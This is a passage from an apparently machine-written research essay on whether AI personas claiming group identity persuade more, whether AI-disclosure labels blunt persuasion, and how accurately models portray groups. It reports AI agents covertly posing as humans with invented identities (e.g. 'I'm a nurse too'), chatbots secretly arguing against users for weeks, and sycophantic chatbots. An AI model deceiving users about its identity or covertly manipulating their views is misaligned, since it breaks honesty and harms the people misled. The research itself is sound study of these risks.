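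Political groups strongly influence their members, but often through the group's known position rather than through any one speaker. In Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), liberal students supported a harsh welfare plan when he told them Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one when he told them Republicans did. Most of the students believed they had judged the plan on its merits.

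Adam Berinsky's *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017) found that a Republican politician was especially good at refuting the false rumour that President Obama's health reform would set up "death panels", and that this worked on people with different politics. The Republican was credible because he had nothing to gain by defending the reform. A Democrat who refuted a rumour that hurt Republicans should gain credibility in the same way. This gives people who want to persuade others a reason to have an AI pose as a disillusioned insider, such as a long-time Republican voter or socialist.

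### An AI's nationality

In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst tested whether Americans resist a chatbot from a rival country (*The persuasive power of large language models…*). They had 403 adults debate either government surveillance or the effects of social media with a chatbot that argued against their view for three rounds. The chatbot was always GPT-4o, but some participants read that it was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one.

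Participants moved about ten points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and the label made no detectable difference. It also didn't change how often they conceded a point or argued back. Before the debate, participants had trusted the Chinese chatbot's integrity and good intentions less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but had rated its competence the same. As in the psychotherapy studies, the speaker's group affected how people felt about the speaker more than it affected what the speaker achieved.

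A moderate effect is still possible. With 403 participants, the experiment could rule out only differences larger than about five points, half of the total shift. The evidence that nationality made no difference was also weaker for surveillance, the political topic, than for social media.

The label identified only the chatbot's maker. ZhengheAI didn't speak as a Chinese citizen or describe living under the kind of surveillance it was discussing. The result is therefore better evidence of how Americans treat foreign products than of how they would treat a persona.

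### An AI's party

A larger experiment found that party does matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject. Some of these beliefs appeal to the left, such as that rent control is beneficial, and some to the right, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk each person out of the belief over three rounds. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, with Donald Trump (for Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans).

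The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Of every thousand people who saw no warning, 344 abandoned the belief completely or switched to the economists' view, compared with 221 of every thousand who saw the stronger warning. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote longer and more argumentative replies, which suggests that they resisted the chatbot's case rather than simply ignoring it.

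The experiment measured the penalty for seeming to belong to the other side, but not any bonus for seeming to be on the listener's side, because DiGiuseppe and Robison did not tell any participants that ChatGPT favoured the participants' own party. The warning also gave people a reason to doubt ChatGPT's facts, which a party label alone would not do.

The findings on nationality and party conflict less than they seem to. In the nationality experiment, a 28% reduction would have been about three points, and Liu and colleagues had too few participants to detect a difference that small reliably.

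In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and discussed it with an AI in September 2025. The AI spoke from the perspective of either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. This is a full group persona, although participants knew it was an AI.

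Kim and colleagues found no sign that a chatbot speaking as a fellow Democrat or fellow Republican made participants' positions more moderate or more extreme when it disagreed with them. If people are persuaded by members of their own group, it should have had some success. Compared with participants whose own-party chatbot agreed with them, those whose chatbot disagreed felt 2.3 points cooler towards their party on a 100-point scale and saw its members as further from their own views.

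The chatbot was polite and had at most four exchanges with each participant, and about a quarter of participants failed a check on whether they had understood its stance. A more forceful persona might have changed more minds. But this experiment comes closer than the others to testing the effect of an AI that seems to belong to the user's group, and it provides no evidence that sharing a party is enough to make an AI more persuasive.

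Personas from the other party had a clearer effect on feelings. A chatbot from the opposing party that agreed with participants made them 4.3 points warmer towards that party. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found a rise of the same size after 500 people talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. They also got better at estimating that party's supporters' views on environmental policy. Democrats, who started with larger misperceptions, improved more than Republicans. These figures compare the same people before and after the conversation, so some of the change may have come from answering the questions twice.

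Almost all the effects had disappeared when Kim and colleagues followed up at least four weeks later. The exception was that people whose own-party chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own views. A persona can evidently change people's views of the group it portrays without changing their views on the issue, and an inaccurate persona could do this as easily as an accurate one.

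### An AI's ethnicity

Evidence on ethnicity is thinner, and the most substantial experiment points away from an in-group advantage. For *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues recruited 498 Black Americans who spoke African American English and 487 LGBTQ people who used Queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A chatbot suggested answers, using standard American English for one video and the participant's own way of speaking for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

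Speakers of African American English and speakers of queer slang both relied more on a chatbot that used standard English than on one that talked as they did, contrary to what Basoah and colleagues had predicted. The African American English speakers also trusted the standard English version more, found it less frustrating and preferred it overall. The queer slang speakers had no significant preference, but they felt more of a social connection with the version that used their slang.

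A chatbot can write in African American English without claiming to be Black. Participants may also have reacted to a poor imitation of the dialect. Someone who finds a chatbot's slang embarrassing might respond differently to plain prose that begins "As a Black man".

In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve users of AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, and had them try a chatbot that took on a racial persona. Some wanted the familiarity of a companion with a background like theirs, while others hoped for an outsider's perspective. Some disliked obvious signs of race but still expected culturally distinctive answers. The study didn't measure persuasion, and twelve people are too few to show how common these reactions are. If the reactions are widespread, though, a persona that works on one member of a group could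 easily annoy another.

Testing an ethnic persona also requires a neutral speaker to compare it with, and the default assistant may not be neutral. In *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (*Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*), Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026) address the possibility that people see AI as white. The Russell Sage Foundation's description of a grant to the same two psychologists, *The Whiteness of AI and Its Implications for Employment Outcomes*, lists trust among the attitudes that might go with this perception, along with beliefs about job losses and AI's objectivity.

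If white users trust an ordinary assistant partly because they perceive it as white, it already has some of the advantages of an in-group messenger for them. Adding a Black persona would then replace one racial identity with another, and researchers who treated the ordinary assistant as having "no identity" would misinterpret their results. A correlation between seeing AI as white and trusting it wouldn't prove that the perception causes the trust. People who use AI at work every day, for example, might differ from others in both respects. To test for a causal effect, researchers would need to randomly vary the assistant's apparent race while keeping its answers the same.

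Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* describes studies in which people project racial biases onto humanoid robots. It also reports that researchers disagree about whether those biases persist outside the laboratory.

### Fitting the message to the listener

Targeting changes the message but not the apparent speaker. The best-known study in which this worked is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025). In it, 900 Americans debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing participants' agreement with its side, though the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 26% to 161%. Without the information, GPT-4 did about as well as the humans.

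Larger experiments have found much smaller benefits. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) showed GPT-4's political messages to more than 8,000 people and found that tailored messages were no more persuasive than untailored ones. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalising the conversation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Training and prompting the models to be persuasive had a much larger effect. These studies deserve more weight than Salvi's because they are larger, although a live debate may give a model more opportunities to use what it knows about an opponent.

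Targeting can also fail. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments with about 650 Americans each. Every participant saw six social media posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some matched the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some matched a very different person, so that an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

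In the first experiment, compared with generic posts, those written for the wrong group raised less money and matched posts had no significant advantage. The second experiment reversed this pattern, with matched posts receiving 13.7% of the available bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. Mismatched appeals therefore raised less than generic ones in only one of the two experiments.

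Participants' ratings were more consistent. In both experiments, they rated GPT-4.5's mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones, but rated the human writers' mismatched and generic posts about the same. GPT-4.5 may have tailored its posts more heavily than the human writers did, so that readers noticed when the tailoring didn't fit them. A campaign that guesses its readers' traits from incomplete data would run the same risk.

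Some studies that appear to support targeting don't isolate its effect. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) asked 1,265 people to judge political statements around the time of the 2024 US election. People who saw both a tailored bot's message and other participants' answers moved further towards the truth than people who saw only the answers. Nobody saw a message from an untailored bot, so the improvement may have come entirely from the accurate information in the tailored messages.

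An AI system can exploit what it knows about a listener without pretending to be anyone in particular. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) secretly gave a chatbot readings of people's heart rates and pupil sizes during debates in virtual reality, and told it to adapt its tone to their apparent state. Participants rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than the same chatbot without the readings. The study had only 24 participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

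### Why these experiments don't test membership claims

The targeting experiments did not require the speaker to belong to the listener's group. GPT-4 could use the fact that its opponent was a Black Democrat without claiming to be one. The donation appeals came from charities, which can write to religious readers about compassion without claiming to share their faith. These experiments can therefore show whether a message suited its audience, but even a null result would leave open whether a speaker with an invented identity could have persuaded the same people.

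*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes comments that covert AI agents posted in a discontinued field experiment. Its coding instructions distinguish "identity targeting", a reference to the other person's identity, from "identity adoption", a first-person claim to an identity. Annotators also record the purpose of a claim, such as gaining credibility or asserting the authority of experience. A single comment can both target and adopt an identity, as when an agent writes to a nurse, "I'm a nurse too, and you know how short-staffed nights are." If the nurse changes her mind, nobody can tell whether the false credential or the apt example persuaded her.

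A covert agent's overall success is weak evidence that its invented identity made it more persuasive. In the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, AI comments changed minds several times as often as human ones, but they were also fluent, prompt and well argued, and the researchers did not randomly assign the false biographies.

A direct test would show readers the same argument, opening with "As a Black man", "As a white man" or no claim of identity. It would also need to vary whether readers believed a person had written it. Both Black and white readers would have to take part, since a Black speaker may persuade white readers by seeming to have relevant experience rather than by sharing their group. Similar tests could compare a Polish citizen with a foreigner, or a lifelong socialist with a lifelong conservative. The experiment would have to deceive participants briefly, which universities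 often permit if the researchers explain the deception afterwards.

### Models that persuade other models

Some researchers avoid deceiving people by using models in their place. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), Roy had one model argue with another, gave both personas, and varied how many traits the personas shared. She measured persuasion by how far the second model's probabilities for different answers shifted after it read the first one's argument. Roy writes that human sceptics "would be ideal" but that she lacked the time and resources to recruit them.

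This method can easily be circular. A model playing a sceptical Polish woman gives responses that its training text makes likely for that character. If people often write that they trust members of their own group, the simulated woman may find a fellow Pole convincing whether or not real Polish women would. The simulation would then reproduce a common belief about persuasion, which researchers could mistake for a measurement.

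Soffer and colleagues provide some evidence that models and people respond differently to group membership. They asked twelve models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about the others' groups and 16.7% when the others belonged to their own group. That is an increase of 3.4 points, compared with 26 points in the human figures. In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer reduced people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, but an ally from the majority's own group made no significant difference to the models.

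The models in this study answered as themselves, not as simulated people, so a model with a detailed human persona might come closer to human behaviour. But researchers would have to check that against real people's answers, which they could then use instead. Simulations are useful for choosing which arguments to test, but they can't show how many voters an in-group messenger would persuade.

### How large the effect might be

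The less persuasive an AI is, the less it matters whether it seems to belong to the user's group. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in 2026, reports a field experiment with 3,160 people on a chatbot platform built for the study. After a four-week settling-in period, some participants' chatbots spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved a different group by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert effect was smaller because persuasive conversations rarely arose by themselves.

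Suppose that seeming to share a listener's party makes an AI 28% more persuasive, as large an effect as the stronger warning about the other party had in the opposite direction. The open conversation would then move people by about 0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.36, which could matter in a close election if enough voters had such a conversation. The covert chatbot would move them by 0.044 instead of 0.034, a difference that even a very large study would struggle to detect. The 28% is probably too high, since the gain from seeming to belong to a listener's group may well be smaller than the loss from seeming to belong to the other.

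The experiments on nationality and party are therefore consistent with shared identity accounting for between zero and about a quarter of an AI's total persuasive power when people know it is an AI. Confidence in that range should be moderate at best, because it comes from short conversations with Americans and mostly from labels that others attached to the AI. There is too little evidence on ethnicity to give a range.

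The effect is least certain when an AI conceals that it is an AI and claims to belong to the reader's group. Research on human speakers suggests this could make it more persuasive, but the results range from almost no benefit in psychotherapy to a gap of fifty percentage points among students who had to answer aloud.

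## Whether disclosure removes the persuasive effect

Suppose a forum puts the words "written by AI" above a post that begins "As a Black man, I've been stopped by the police eleven times." A reader who sees the label may no longer think a particular man was stopped, but she may be just as likely to accept what the post says about policing. In that case, the label would satisfy people who object to personas because they deceive, but not people who worry that the post could influence how she votes.

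### Labels on political messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024, they had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies that few people have firm views on, such as paying college athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, others saw one saying that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label.

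On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label did not measurably reduce this effect, even though 95% of those who saw it believed it. Compared with no label, it changed the result by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under two points either way. It also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. However, the label used the phrase "expert AI model", which sounds more authoritative than the plain notices most laws require.

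Conversations have produced similar results. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), Claude argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, telling some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. Both versions were persuasive, and their effects differed by 0.00 on a five-point scale straight afterwards and 0.02 five weeks later. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o disputed conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs with 955 people. Whether it was introduced as an AI or as an "expert" made no significant difference.

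Disclosure may not remove the persuasive effect because people seem to be persuaded mainly by the content of an argument, and a correct statistic about rents is equally good evidence whether a person or a model supplies it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that participants believed. Participants overwhelmingly said they found its facts, evidence and logic persuasive, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise.

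AI labels may reduce persuasion more when a message claims membership in a group, because "I've been stopped eleven times" is no evidence if nobody was stopped. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately used messages built on evidence and expert opinion. They expect a label to reduce persuasion more when an AI's message sounds more human, but their experiment didn't test such a message.

### Contrary results from health

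The clearest evidence that a label can reduce persuasion comes from Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited people in the US and Britain who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and had Claude Sonnet 4 dispute a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, confidence in the theory fell by 7 points out of 100. Among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, it fell by about 13. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues had expected people to see the AI as more neutral, and so to find it more persuasive.

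The six-point gap is probably too large. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of that group. If those people had moved only as far as the participants who knew they were talking to an AI, including them would have reduced the gap to about four points. The chatbot also wrote in a deliberately human style with both groups, which may have seemed odd coming from a declared AI. Even so, the result gives the company behind the "Nigerian" health chatbot a commercial reason to let patients think it is a person.

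Some earlier studies also found that people rate messages lower when told an AI wrote them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one study in which people disliked vaccine messages labelled as AI-written, and another in which they judged arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one. Both studies measured how people rated the messages, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely track how much a message changes minds.

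In video, the effect of disclosure may depend on how realistic the avatar looks. In *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, disclosure slightly lowered ratings of usefulness and engagement for lifelike avatars, but made animated ones seem clearer and more useful. Viewers learn more from a label when the face could pass for a real one, as Emma's could.

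### Saying what the AI is trying to do

Telling people an AI's purpose reduces its persuasive effect much more than telling them that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the two disclosures in July 2026, the week before the EU's disclosure duty took effect. Each of 1,500 British adults talked with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies. Participants moved towards its position by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Those who saw the label and a card explaining that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and hide that aim moved 6.3 points.

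All three groups had read that the chatbot represented a campaign promoting the policy. Knowing this therefore left the chatbot highly persuasive until people also saw what the campaign had told it to do. The party whose chatbot plays a retired Polish miner has the same problem, because its disclosure gives much the same facts as the ineffective label. Naming the party might help more, since even the milder warning about party bias cut persuasion by 23% in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. But it would mainly protect the party's opponents, and it might reassure its supporters.

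A general warning can also reduce persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about housing or to Grok 4.5 about one of fifteen political questions. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present one side selectively. Warnings cut attitude change by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference, and people's general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

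Warnings did not reduce the influence of a flattering chatbot. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A stronger banner, which warned that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, lowered their trust in the chatbot. But they remained about as sure that they had been right, and no more willing to make amends.

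An in-group persona could persuade through its claims or by making people feel understood. If the miner chatbot relies on claims about pensions, a warning should prompt listeners to question them. If it instead makes retired miners feel that one of their own understands them, it is closer to the flattering chatbot, and a warning may lower their opinion of it without reducing its influence.

### A disclosed AI with a group identity

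No published experiment seems to vary both whether an AI discloses that it is an AI and whether it claims to belong to the listener's group. The experiments by Kim and colleagues on political party and by Liu and colleagues on nationality had no condition in which participants believed the speaker was human.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* addresses part of this question, for personas from the other party. The study offered 608 Democrats and Republicans a choice between a three-minute conversation about immigration with a supporter of the other party and time spent reflecting on their own death. Knowing that the opponent was artificial made people more willing to listen. They would accept an average of 9.7 minutes of reflection to avoid a human opponent, but only 5.1 minutes to avoid an AI playing one.

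The disclosed persona still affected participants. In another of the paper's experiments, Democrats who talked to an AI playing a Republican rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 for those who chatted with an AI about cats and dogs. In a later experiment, most of the gain disappeared within a week. These results concern feelings about an opposing group, so they don't show whether a disclosed persona from the listener's own group would persuade the listener in an argument.

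*A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* (2026), a small health study, tested shared identity more directly, using a prototype chatbot that encourages Black women to get breast cancer screening. A doctor persona raised trust compared with the control version, while a peer persona had no statistically significant effect on trust. The study was slightly too small to rule out a benefit from the peer persona. If the pattern holds, patients respond more to apparent medical expertise than to a speaker like themselves, yet medical credentials are among the things a chatbot should be least free to invent.

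### What people notice without a label

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no label. They had typed into a chat window and received polished, well-informed replies, so almost none of them had a false belief for the label to correct.

People are much worse at spotting an AI when it appears among humans. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked on short tasks in online teams of three, many of which included undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, they identified 32% of their AI teammates and 28% of their human teammates as AI, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. People who knew more about AI did no better. Participants were suspicious of teammates who replied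 quickly, wrote fluently or seemed scripted, but these signs were only weakly related to who was an AI. Software could accurately tell the two apart from the same conversations, so they contained useful clues that people missed.

It is similarly hard to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people recognised AI text with 50% to 52% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When Gallegos and colleagues left a message unlabelled, 39% of readers thought a person had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

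Many experiments have therefore tested labels where people need them least. Someone reading a forum is in much the same position as Yan and colleagues' participants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their results don't show whether labels are useful in social media feeds. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment is closer to that situation, and it suggests that a label would correct many readers' beliefs about the author but leave a factual argument about as persuasive as before.

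### Labels that people miss or lose

Experiments also make labels unusually hard to miss. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed theirs for at least ten seconds before the chat and repeated it above and below the messages throughout. Afterwards, 98% of participants who had seen the label said they remembered it, but so did 30% of those who hadn't, so self-reported recall can overstate how many people noticed it. In ordinary products, a notice can scroll out of view, as the one above Big sis Billie's messages did.

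People also forget details about a chatbot. Liu and colleagues excluded 40 of 443 participants who couldn't correctly recall details such as the chatbot's name or country shortly after a three-round conversation. Repeating a notice helps people remember it, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that they may get used to it and stop responding.

A more basic problem for text is that copying can remove the disclosure. A forum's label is part of the page, not the post's text, so someone who pastes a post that says "As a Black man" into a group chat leaves the label behind. A screenshot can also crop it out.

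Hidden watermarks solve part of this problem. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, slightly changes a model's odds of picking each token, leaving a statistical pattern that software can detect. The pattern survives copying, but it weakens when someone thoroughly rewrites or translates the text, and a short post may contain too few words for a reliable test. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave the watermark out. Readers won't know about the watermark unless a platform checks for it and displays the result.

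Labelling only some AI text could even help impostors. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when only some false headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe the false headlines without them. If readers come to expect labels on AI text, an AI post that has lost its label may look more human than it does now.

### What the disclosure view can rely on

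Nearly all people who see an AI label believe it, which is good evidence for disclosure if the main objection is to deception. The message stays persuasive, but a reader who knows that an AI wrote an argument and finds it convincing has not been deceived about its author. Making an AI less persuasive can also do harm. Ballot and colleagues' chatbot argued against false beliefs about COVID-19, and it changed fewer minds when people knew it was an AI.

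An AI label alone is not enough to protect voters. In short experiments, a statement of purpose reduces a persuasive chatbot's effect by only about half. It also depends on the campaign describing its instructions honestly, which is unlikely if the campaign has its chatbot pose as a miner.

The forum post is harder still, because the user can delete a label before anyone else reads it. Supporters of disclosure therefore have to judge what the user is likely to do with the post before deciding whether the model should write it, even though a simple disclosure rule was supposed to avoid such judgements about purpose.

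## How accurately models portray the groups they speak as

Telling users that a persona is an AI doesn't correct an inaccurate portrayal. A student who knows that a simulated socialist is an AI may still learn to answer arguments that few socialists make.

### How researchers measure accuracy

The usual test puts questions from a real survey to a persona and compares its answers with those of the people it represents. Averages are the simplest thing to compare, but they can hide a lot. Suppose pollsters ask 100 Polish pensioners whether the state should raise the retirement age, on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and a researcher has a model answer as 100 Polish pensioners. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

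| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pensioners | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Simulated pensioners | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |

The averages are identical, but 60 of the real pensioners chose one of the two extreme answers and none of the simulated ones did. Total variation distance, a common measure of this error, is the share of answers that would have to change for the two rows to match. Here it is 60 in 100, or 0.6. Wasserstein distance also counts how far the answers would have to move. Thirty would move two points down and thirty would move two points up, for a total of 120 points, or an average of 1.2 per pensioner. Some papers then divide by the length of the scale, here four points, which gives 0.3.

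When a simulation understates how much answers vary within each group, it also makes group membership seem to matter more than it does. Suppose students average 4 on the same question, and their answers vary as much as the pensioners' do in each row. Knowing whether someone is a student or a pensioner then explains about 9% of the variation in answers among real people but about 56% in the simulation, although the averages are one point apart in both.

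For open-ended text, such as a persona's description of its day, researchers convert each reply into numbers that represent its meaning and calculate how far apart the replies are on average. They also look for marked words, which personas from one group use significantly more often than personas from an "unmarked" default group, usually white people or men. "Heritage" is a typical example. Real groups do talk about different things, so a marked word isn't always a stereotype, and it helps to compare the personas' text with what real members write.

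### Insiders and outsiders

A model's persona can resemble members of a group or outsiders' idea of that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested which in *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They recruited 3,200 people in the US, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as a member of a group they didn't belong to. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller models then answered each question 100 times as each identity. The researchers used six measures to compare the models' replies with those from each set of participants.

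Four models, speaking as members of different groups, described what it is like to belong to each group in American society today. Six measures for each model gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the pattern was weaker and the groups affected were partly different. The answers resembled outsiders' imitations in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 26 for women, but only 15 for white people. When the models judged whether a message was offensive, personas made little difference.

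When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted person imagining blindness might well write that, but a blind person has no obvious reason to mention it when discussing immigration.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. When a text names a group, the author is often an outsider describing it, so a model given the label "a blind person" tends to draw on writing about blind people rather than by them. This could also explain the result for white people, since in the US other people mention their race but they seldom do so themselves.

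They also predicted that models would flatten groups, because training rewards a model for the most likely continuation, which favours a group's most common view over its rarer ones. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. Across 100 replies on a five-point scale, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the points. Their non-binary personas repeatedly mentioned the hardship of having their pronouns ignored. The real non-binary participants varied more, and one, for example, used both "he" and "they".

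### Stereotypes that read as compliments

The models in that study date from 2023, but later ones have similar faults. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared self-descriptions by 126 people with those of 1,512 matching personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. Both groups answered the same six questions, such as "Please describe your average day."

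The people wrote mostly about work, family and home, whatever their race. The Hispanic personas brought up salsa and their *abuela* (grandmother), the Asian ones kimchi and immigrant parents, and the Black ones jazz, resilience and Atlanta. White personas had fewer marked words, among them "hiking", "honesty" and "Midwest". Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* gives the example of a persona of a 50-year-old African American woman who talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. Real women might mention one or two of these, but few would mention all four.

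Filters for abusive language would miss this kind of stereotype because the tone is so warm. Software that rates positivity from −1 to 1 gave the Hispanic personas' writing 0.81 and the Hispanic participants' writing 0.48. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) reports the same mix of positivity and stereotyping in user profiles for product design. Readers found AI-written profiles clearer and more consistent than those written by novices, but also rosier and more stereotypical.

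The Penn State study's design probably exaggerates the contrast. Nobody prompted the human participants to write about race, but every persona prompt mentioned it, and some mentioned nothing else. With a race-only prompt, every Asian persona started from the same description, so the replies were bound to be alike. But the white personas also shared one description, yet scored 1.68 for variety, compared with 1.11 for the Asian personas. The human scores for the two groups were nearly equal, at 1.92 and 1.86.

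*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found much the same vocabulary in five open models. Responses for Black personas used "resilience" and "strength", those for non-white personas generally used "heritage" and "culture", and those for Middle Eastern personas used "faith". Responses for white men used "beer" and "straightforward". Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to have the most marked words and the least variety. The models also sometimes answered English prompts in Spanish when given a Hispanic persona, but almost never switched to a language associated with any other group.

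### Too little variety within groups

Lutz and colleagues also had the personas answer 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The answers from Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were further from the real groups' answers than random guesses, which had a Wasserstein distance of 0.25. The much smaller OLMo 2 7B came closest, at 0.13.

Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two larger models, was good at picking the majority answer, but it scored badly because it put more than 99.9% of its probability on one option in 88% of cases. Real groups are almost never that unanimous.

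Asking again doesn't restore the variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), GPT-4o answered each question 50 times as the same persona. For 57% of persona-question pairs, it gave the same answer every time. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts. The training that teaches models to follow instructions seems partly responsible, because versions without it did better in all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared. A researcher who wants 500 simulated voters may therefore get only a few distinct voters, each repeated many times.

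When simulated answers vary too little, identity seems to determine people's views more than it does. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each based on a real respondent to the European Social Survey. The facts in the profiles accounted for 19% of the variation in the real people's answers. In the simulated answers, the same facts produced variation equal to 62% of the total variation in the real answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. The personas came closer to the typical answer for their profile than real people with that profile did, but their answers revealed little about the individuals they were based on, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.26.

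*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found the same exaggeration in two Claude and two Llama models. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest. Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of flattening, but a simulation can do both at once, as with the pensioners and students, because the exaggeration concerns differences between groups, while Wang and colleagues measured variety within them.

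*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* seems to conflict with this. It reports that groups whose real members disagree strongly often gave very similar answers when a model played them. Models may be exaggerating the differences that stereotypes predict and missing others. That would fit another finding by Chen and colleagues, that simulations misidentified the group with the most extreme view on a question in 50% to 72% of cases.

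### Toxic and less capable personas

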